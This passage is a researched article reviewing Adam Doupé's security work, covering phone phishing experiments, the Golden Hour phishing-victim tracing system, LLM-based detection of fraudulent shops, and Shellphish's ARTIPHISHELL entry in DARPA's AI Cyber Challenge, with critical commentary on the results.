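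The paper's abstract instead names spoofed caller ID, meaning a faked number or name on the phone's display, as the key factor. The tests support this less well, because the difference between showing a name and showing none could be chance, and the area code result rests on 12 people against two. In ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), Doupé called for countermeasures against spoofing and warned that "caller ID cannot be trusted". He and the same co-authors had been proposing an authenticated caller ID system since 2016. Such a system would still be useful, since a scammer posing as an employer has good reason to fake the employer's number.

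The survey at the end of the call suggests that public warnings work. Most people who explained why they doubted the IRS calls said they knew the agency would not call like this or had heard of such scams. Two people distrusted the university call because they were asked for only four digits. They thought a real payroll office would want the whole number, so they might have believed the call if they had been asked for all of it.

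The researchers could not ask for consent in advance without spoiling the experiment. ASU's ethics board approved the plan, with safeguards. The system called each person only once and recorded that someone had pressed a key, but not which one. A researcher's own voice then explained the study, though people who hung up early missed the explanation. The university's help desk knew about the calls, but the journalism school did not. The school spotted them within three hours and emailed a warning to its staff and faculty. After complaints, the researchers paused the calls for about 12 hours while the board reviewed the study. The board then let them finish.

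University employees at their desks are a poor sample of the American public, most of whom use mobile phones. Some people also said they had entered false digits. The study is therefore better evidence of which scams work best than of how many people would fall for one. Its synthesized voices are also dated. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), by other researchers, examines scam calls that combine AI clones of familiar voices with trusted caller IDs.

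### Phishing from the first victim to the last

Counting the visitors to a phishing site is hard because the criminals control the server. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do it without access to the server. Adam Oest, then at ASU, led the study with colleagues there and at PayPal and Google. Doupé is the eighth of nine authors.

Many fake pages load a company's logo from the real company's website. When a visitor's browser requests the logo, the request can reveal which page it is for. Other fake pages send victims to the real site after taking their passwords, which leaves a similar trace. The company's own logs therefore record visits to many of the pages that impersonate it.

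The researchers built a system called Golden Hour to extract these visits:

1. It collects requests for the company's images and other files, along with visits that arrive from other websites.
2. It discards traffic from the company's own pages and approved partners.
3. It compares the remaining addresses with lists of reported phishing sites.
4. It identifies visits by automated programs, such as security companies' crawlers.
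5. It uses cookies from earlier visits to the real site to link victims to their accounts, so that the company can protect them.

They applied it to records from an unnamed major financial company, covering October 2018 through September 2019. After cleaning, the data covered 19.4 million page visits and other web events at 404,628 phishing addresses. The abstract gives the number of victims as 4.8 million, but the paper's breakdown shows that this is the number of events linked to known customers. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

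To complete the timeline, the researchers added phishing emails that customers had reported and the company's records of fraud. An average attack went as follows, with times counted from its first appearance on a list of phishing sites:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 hours 44 minutes before | First victim arrives |
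| 0 | Detection |
| About 7 hours after | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| 12 hours 26 minutes after | Last victim arrives |

An average attack lasted about 21 hours from first victim to last. Victims kept visiting the sites after detection, partly because browsers take time to receive and show warnings. Attacks were still 72% as effective an hour after detection as before it, falling to 44% after two hours and below 10% after seven. Faster warnings would help, but finding the sites sooner would help more, because almost 63% of visits came before detection.

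At least 7.4% of the known customers who visited a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after the visit. The researchers consider this a minimum because they could not trace other visitors or see fraud at other companies. They cannot prove that phishing caused every case, though the order of events makes it likely. About 64% of these victims' passwords turned up in public collections of stolen data, after about seven days on average, which suggests that criminals tend to use an account before selling the password.

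The largest 10% of the attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. Stopping the few most sophisticated attacks would therefore protect far more people than taking down many small ones. Many phishing sites use "cloaking", showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security crawler.

Golden Hour detected about 39% of the known phishing sites that targeted the company. It misses fake pages that use their own copies of the company's images and never send victims to the real site. Criminals who read the paper could easily switch to that design. The company still used the system to secure tens of thousands of accounts during the study.

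Oest and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium and second place in that year's Internet Defense Prize, which Facebook sponsored. Penghui Zhang then led two studies of cloaking, again with Doupé as a co-author. *CrawlPhish* (2021), a large-scale analysis of cloaking, won a Best Student Paper Award. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2022) proposed protecting people by deliberately triggering cloaking, so that a phishing site hides from its intended victim.

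### Fraudulent shops and language models

A fraudulent online shop takes customers' money and sends counterfeit goods or nothing. It does not have to imitate a particular brand, so there may be no original site to compare it with. Americans reported losing $392 million to online shopping scams in 2023.

Marzieh Bitaab, Doupé and others had already built a detector called Beyond Phish, published in 2023. It relied on hand-picked features that scammers can easily change, such as the length of a site's address and suspicious words in it. Beyond Phish caught 90% of fraudulent shops in its original test data, with duplicates removed, but 22% of those collected in May and June 2024.

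In *ScamNet* (2025), Bitaab, Karimi and seven colleagues, the last of them Doupé, tried large language models instead. They first gave GPT-4 information about each site and asked whether the site was fraudulent. Without examples, GPT-4 caught 91% of the fraudulent shops in the older data but wrongly flagged 11% of the legitimate ones. With two examples, it wrongly flagged fewer legitimate shops but caught only 69% of the fraudulent ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what today's models could do.

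The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for the task. Its input is the site's address, main page, links to other sites and domain registration record. They first trained it on about 19,000 sites labeled legitimate or fraudulent, then on 200 example explanations so that it could give reasons. To produce these examples, they wrote a few explanations, had GPT-4 draft more in the same style, and corrected a random selection of 200 by hand.

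The table shows how the models did on the 2024 shops, which none of them had seen in training:

| Model | Fraudulent shops caught | Legitimate shops wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond Phish | 22.35% | 7.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained for the task | 84.55% | 26.05% |
| ScamNet | 95.59% | 0.57% |

ScamNet was trained on the same 2018–2021 data as Beyond Phish, so newer examples cannot explain its advantage. The most likely reason is that a language model can use the whole text of a page, which is harder for a scammer to disguise than an address. ScamNet wrongly flagged few legitimate shops, but about 15% of the shops in this test were fraudulent. If only 1% of the shops it checked were fraudulent, more than a third of those it flagged would be legitimate.

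The explanations are meant to address this problem by letting a human analyst read the reasons before blocking a site. Three security experts scored a sample from sites that ScamNet had classified correctly. They judged 92 of 100 explanations for legitimate shops entirely relevant. For fraudulent shops, only 20 of the 96 scores listed were that high, and the other 76 explanations were mostly relevant. The explanations were therefore less relevant for fraudulent shops, where an analyst would need them most. The scores also measure whether a reason fits the site, which does not prove that the model relied on it.

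A companion study, *ScamMagnifier* by Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025), looked for the merchant IDs of fraudulent shopping sites, which are the account numbers under which payment companies process their sales. It also lists Doupé last, and its authors include researchers at Amazon, where Oest now worked, and X Corp. They collected more than 1.1 million shopping sites between May 2023 and June 2024, and a machine learning model flagged 46,746 of them as fraudulent. A scammer can open a new website cheaply, but many merchant IDs are hard to obtain because payment companies check the businesses they accept. Shops that look unrelated may therefore share an ID, which can expose them as the work of the same people.

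## Hacking contests and AI that finds and repairs flaws

After years of playing in and running hacking contests, Doupé helped lead a team that entered an AI system in a contest that barred human players.

### Running a contest

As a doctoral student, Doupé helped organize iCTF, UC Santa Barbara's international capture-the-flag contest. About 900 students on 72 teams played in December 2010. He and seven colleagues designed that year's contest partly as an experiment, which they described in *Hit 'em Where It Hurts* (2011). They wanted data on how well attackers understand a target, so teams had to attack a service when a fictional country's operations depended on it.

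From 2018 to 2021 he belonged to the Order of the Overflow, the group that ran the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON. In such a contest, each team defends its own copy of the same programs and attacks everyone else's. The organizers write the programs and plant vulnerabilities that are hard to find but possible to exploit in a weekend. They also replace the flags regularly, so a stolen flag proves a recent break-in.

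Judging defense is harder than judging attack. A team could stop every attack by switching off its programs, so the organizers keep sending ordinary requests and take away points if a program stops answering them properly. A good patch has to block the exploit and leave the program working. The AI Cyber Challenge judged AI systems by the same two tests.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's earlier contest between machines, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016. Automatic systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest, but exploited only 20 of the 87, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and let the systems use large language models. ARPA-H helped run it because hospitals depend on such software. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning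 system.

Shellphish entered a system called ARTIPHISHELL. The team received $1 million in March 2024 to start work and another $2 million that August, according to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024). Each of the seven teams that got through the semifinal received $2 million. ASU's later articles can give the impression that Shellphish won the whole contest. *From hackademic to funded founder*, for example, mentions the $2 million beside a photograph of the team's trophy from the 2025 final.

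The team had 25 people from ASU, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue, with ASU in the lead. Most were doctoral students, including Wil Gibbs, who works with Doupé and co-led the team. Doupé, Bao, Wang and Shoshitaishvili were its faculty leaders at ASU, and his former teachers Vigna and Kruegel led the Santa Barbara group. Doupé's personal share in ARTIPHISHELL is therefore much smaller than in the scanner from his dissertation.

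Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final, based on the organizers' database and all seven systems' code. Each system ran for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored part had 48 challenges in C and Java programs, with 63 planted vulnerabilities. In 16 challenges the system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 it had to check a recent change to one. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, but a system could still score on them by finding a real one.

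| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the proof, patch and warning for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three kinds of submission lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. Patches earned the most because they help developers the most. The organizers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. They also cut a team's score for wrong submissions, but a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6%.

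### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

Suppose a program reads photo files and sets aside 64 bytes for the caption. It does not check the caption length given in the file, so a longer caption overwrites neighboring memory. Random data would almost never expose this flaw, because the program rejects anything that does not look like a photo.

ARTIPHISHELL would approach such a program roughly as follows:

1. It gathers starting inputs. The team had collected sample files from public databases before the contest, and language models wrote short Python scripts to generate more.
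2. It fuzzes the program with variations on these files. If the fuzzer gets stuck at a check, a language model writes an input to get past it.
3. Meanwhile it ranks the parts of the code most likely to contain a flaw. Language models and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, each give a score, and the system adds up the weighted votes.
4. It tries to prove the most suspicious cases. One AI agent looks for an input that reaches the code, and another tries to make the code fail. Their near misses go to the fuzzer as new starting points, and the fuzzer's results go back to the agents.
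5. It looks for the cause of each crash, which may be far from the line where the program stopped. In the example, the program might crash long after it read the caption.
6. Two patching tools propose repairs. One is an agent that explores the code freely. The other uses program analysis to choose what a language model needs to see, then asks it for a small fix in a single attempt.
7. It builds the patched program, runs the crashing inputs and the project's own tests, asks a language model whether the repair is genuine, and fuzzes the result briefly.
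8. It picks the smallest set of patches that covers all the known crashes, and waits at least an hour before submitting in case a better set turns up.

Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components in the system and judged its range of techniques the widest in the final. It was the only finalist in which a language model annotated programs to give the fuzzer extra guidance. Building it took a lot of computing. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* refers to about 10 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

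The checks in step 7 can catch a bad patch, but none of them proves that a patch is right. The ACTION AI Institute, which Vigna directs at Santa Barbara, therefore goes too far in describing the system's patches as "mathematically sound".

### Fifth place

Shellphish submitted its system on June 26, 2025, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON that August. Shellphish came fifth. The table gives each team's points:

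| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
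| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Since a proof earned at most two points and a patch at most six, Shellphish must have had at least 24 successful proofs and 10 successful patches. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches.

Shellphish scored close to the second, third and fourth teams for proving that flaws existed, but earned about half as many points for patches as Trail of Bits or Theori. Breakdowns distorted everyone's scores, so this gap does not show that Shellphish's patching methods were worse. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software ruined its patch score, and Shellphish lost points through a configuration problem on flaws that simple tools could handle. Team Atlanta built much of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had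 stopped.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that building a technically advanced system and engineering it well are separate challenges. They estimate that a system that used only basic techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three. ARTIPHISHELL had 53 components, so many things could go wrong.

Shellphish's caution kept its penalty for inaccurate submissions to 0.1 points, the lowest of any team. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have finished second. But under the scoring rules, caution did little for a team in Shellphish's position, which would still have finished fifth with 16 more points.

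### The code and the startup

All seven finalists released their systems as open source. AIxCC, the contest's archive, links to the semifinal and final versions of ARTIPHISHELL. Gibbs and several teammates, including Lukas Dresel, founded a company called Artiphishell, which has raised about $1.5 million.

The company's product examines warnings from scanners that businesses already run, rather than hunting for new flaws as the contest system did. These scanners produce thousands of warnings, most of them unimportant, and Artiphishell tries to find out which are real. It checks whether an attacker could reach the code in question, tries to trigger the flaw, and writes a patch if it succeeds. In one test it reproduced the flaws behind about 50 of 1,000 warnings.

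Those 50 come with evidence that a customer can check by running the input. The other 950 are less certain, since the system may just not have been good enough to trigger the flaw. Artiphishell moves such warnings down the list, which is sensible as long as customers do not take a low priority to mean that there is no flaw. Doupé said of Gibbs that he was "confident that he and the team will succeed", though he is not a neutral judge of his own student's company.

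### Doupé's views on AI

Doupé told ASU News in January 2025 that he had played with AI and found it fun, but was not sure it would be useful until his team began work on the AI Cyber Challenge. By September 2024 he was arguing that companies needed AI systems that find and repair flaws. He said a company may hire good consultants to audit its software, but they fix what they find and move on, and nobody tests the system the week after.

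In the January interview, Doupé said there had been no good automatic way to write a patch before language models, which he called "very, very good" at it. He said they did not solve everything and that his field still needed the tools it had built over the years.

The 2025 final gives some support to his view of patching. Zhang and colleagues later gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, an input that triggered each of the 63 planted flaws. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it correctly patched 33 of them, at a total cost of about $120. Two reviewers checked the patches by hand because some that passed every automatic test were still wrong. Fixing about half the flaws falls short of "very, very good" if the aim is to leave the job to a machine, but it is a large advance on having no good method, and models have improved a lot since.

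How well the older tools worked depended on the programming language. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often expected highly structured input, which random changes tend to break. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and had the second-best score for proofs. Theori (2025) built a full pipeline for proving flaws without fuzzing and earned the most points for proofs in Java, but it also ran fuzzers, so its result does not show that a team could do without them. Team Atlanta won with a mixture of methods, much as Doupé would have expected.

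Doupé's greatest hope was for a system that checks code as soon as a developer writes it and immediately suggests a fix, before the software is released. Normally a company tests its code, releases it, and then waits for friendly and hostile hackers to find what it missed. Even when a friendly hacker reports a flaw, Doupé said, it may have been exposed for months or years.

The challenges in which systems had to check a recent change were a fair test of this idea. Across the whole final, the seven systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. According to the ACTION AI Institute, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and finding and fixing a flaw cost about $152. That is quick and cheap enough for routine use, although the $152 excludes the millions of dollars spent on building the systems. These systems were among the best of 2025, but in six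 days they still missed almost a quarter of the planted flaws, so a developer could not have treated a clean result as proof that the code was safe.

In a May 2026 ASU News interview about a new conference, Doupé talked more about attackers than he had before. He said that if AI lets them work faster or on a larger scale, defenders must be "just as relentless" in learning to use it.

Other evidence from 2026 supports his premise. In June an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. Campus Technology's *Research Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from around that August's Black Hat security conference. The research suggests, in terms very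 close to Doupé's, that AI has made attacks faster and more numerous but has not replaced the methods defenders already know.

It is more doubtful whether equal effort is enough. Alon Shakevsky of UC Berkeley, in an abstract for Stanford and UC Berkeley's *Bay Area Security Day* (2026), points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender must deal with every flaw an attacker could use. Repairing flaws may also now limit defenders more than finding them does. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security leaders said AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. If so, defenders who use AI only to find flaws will mostly add to their backlog of repairs.

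This makes Doupé's 2025 proposal look better than his 2026 slogan. When a developer fixes a flaw before release, no customer has to install an update and no attacker can study the patch to find the flaw. The proposal helps much less with software already in use. For example, a hospital that must recertify a device after every update gains little from having a patch written in 45 minutes.

### SynSec

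The AI Cyber Challenge had tested how well machines could find and repair flaws without help. The new conference, SynSec, applied that idea to research, testing how well machines could choose experiments, write papers and review them.

The main track requires an AI system to be first author, whereas researchers usually use AI as a tool and take the credit themselves. The organizers also planned to have an AI give the talk for some papers. ASU News reported that the organizers would publish the accepted papers' source files and the AI reviewers' reasoning so that outsiders could see why a paper was accepted. Topics ranged from cryptography to attacks on hardware. Shoshitaishvili expects human researchers to do less direct problem-solving and more supervising and interpreting.

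Doupé was already interested in how his field judges papers. His 2025 keynote at CSET, a workshop on security experiments, was titled "An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security". SynSec's human "shadow" committee lets him compare human and AI reviewers directly.

Human reviewers often disagree with one another, so a gap between the two committees would mean little unless the organizers also knew how far apart two human committees would be. Close agreement could also mislead, if both committees accepted the same well-written but mistaken paper. Security reviewers have an advantage because they can often test a paper's claims directly, for example by running the exploit it describes.
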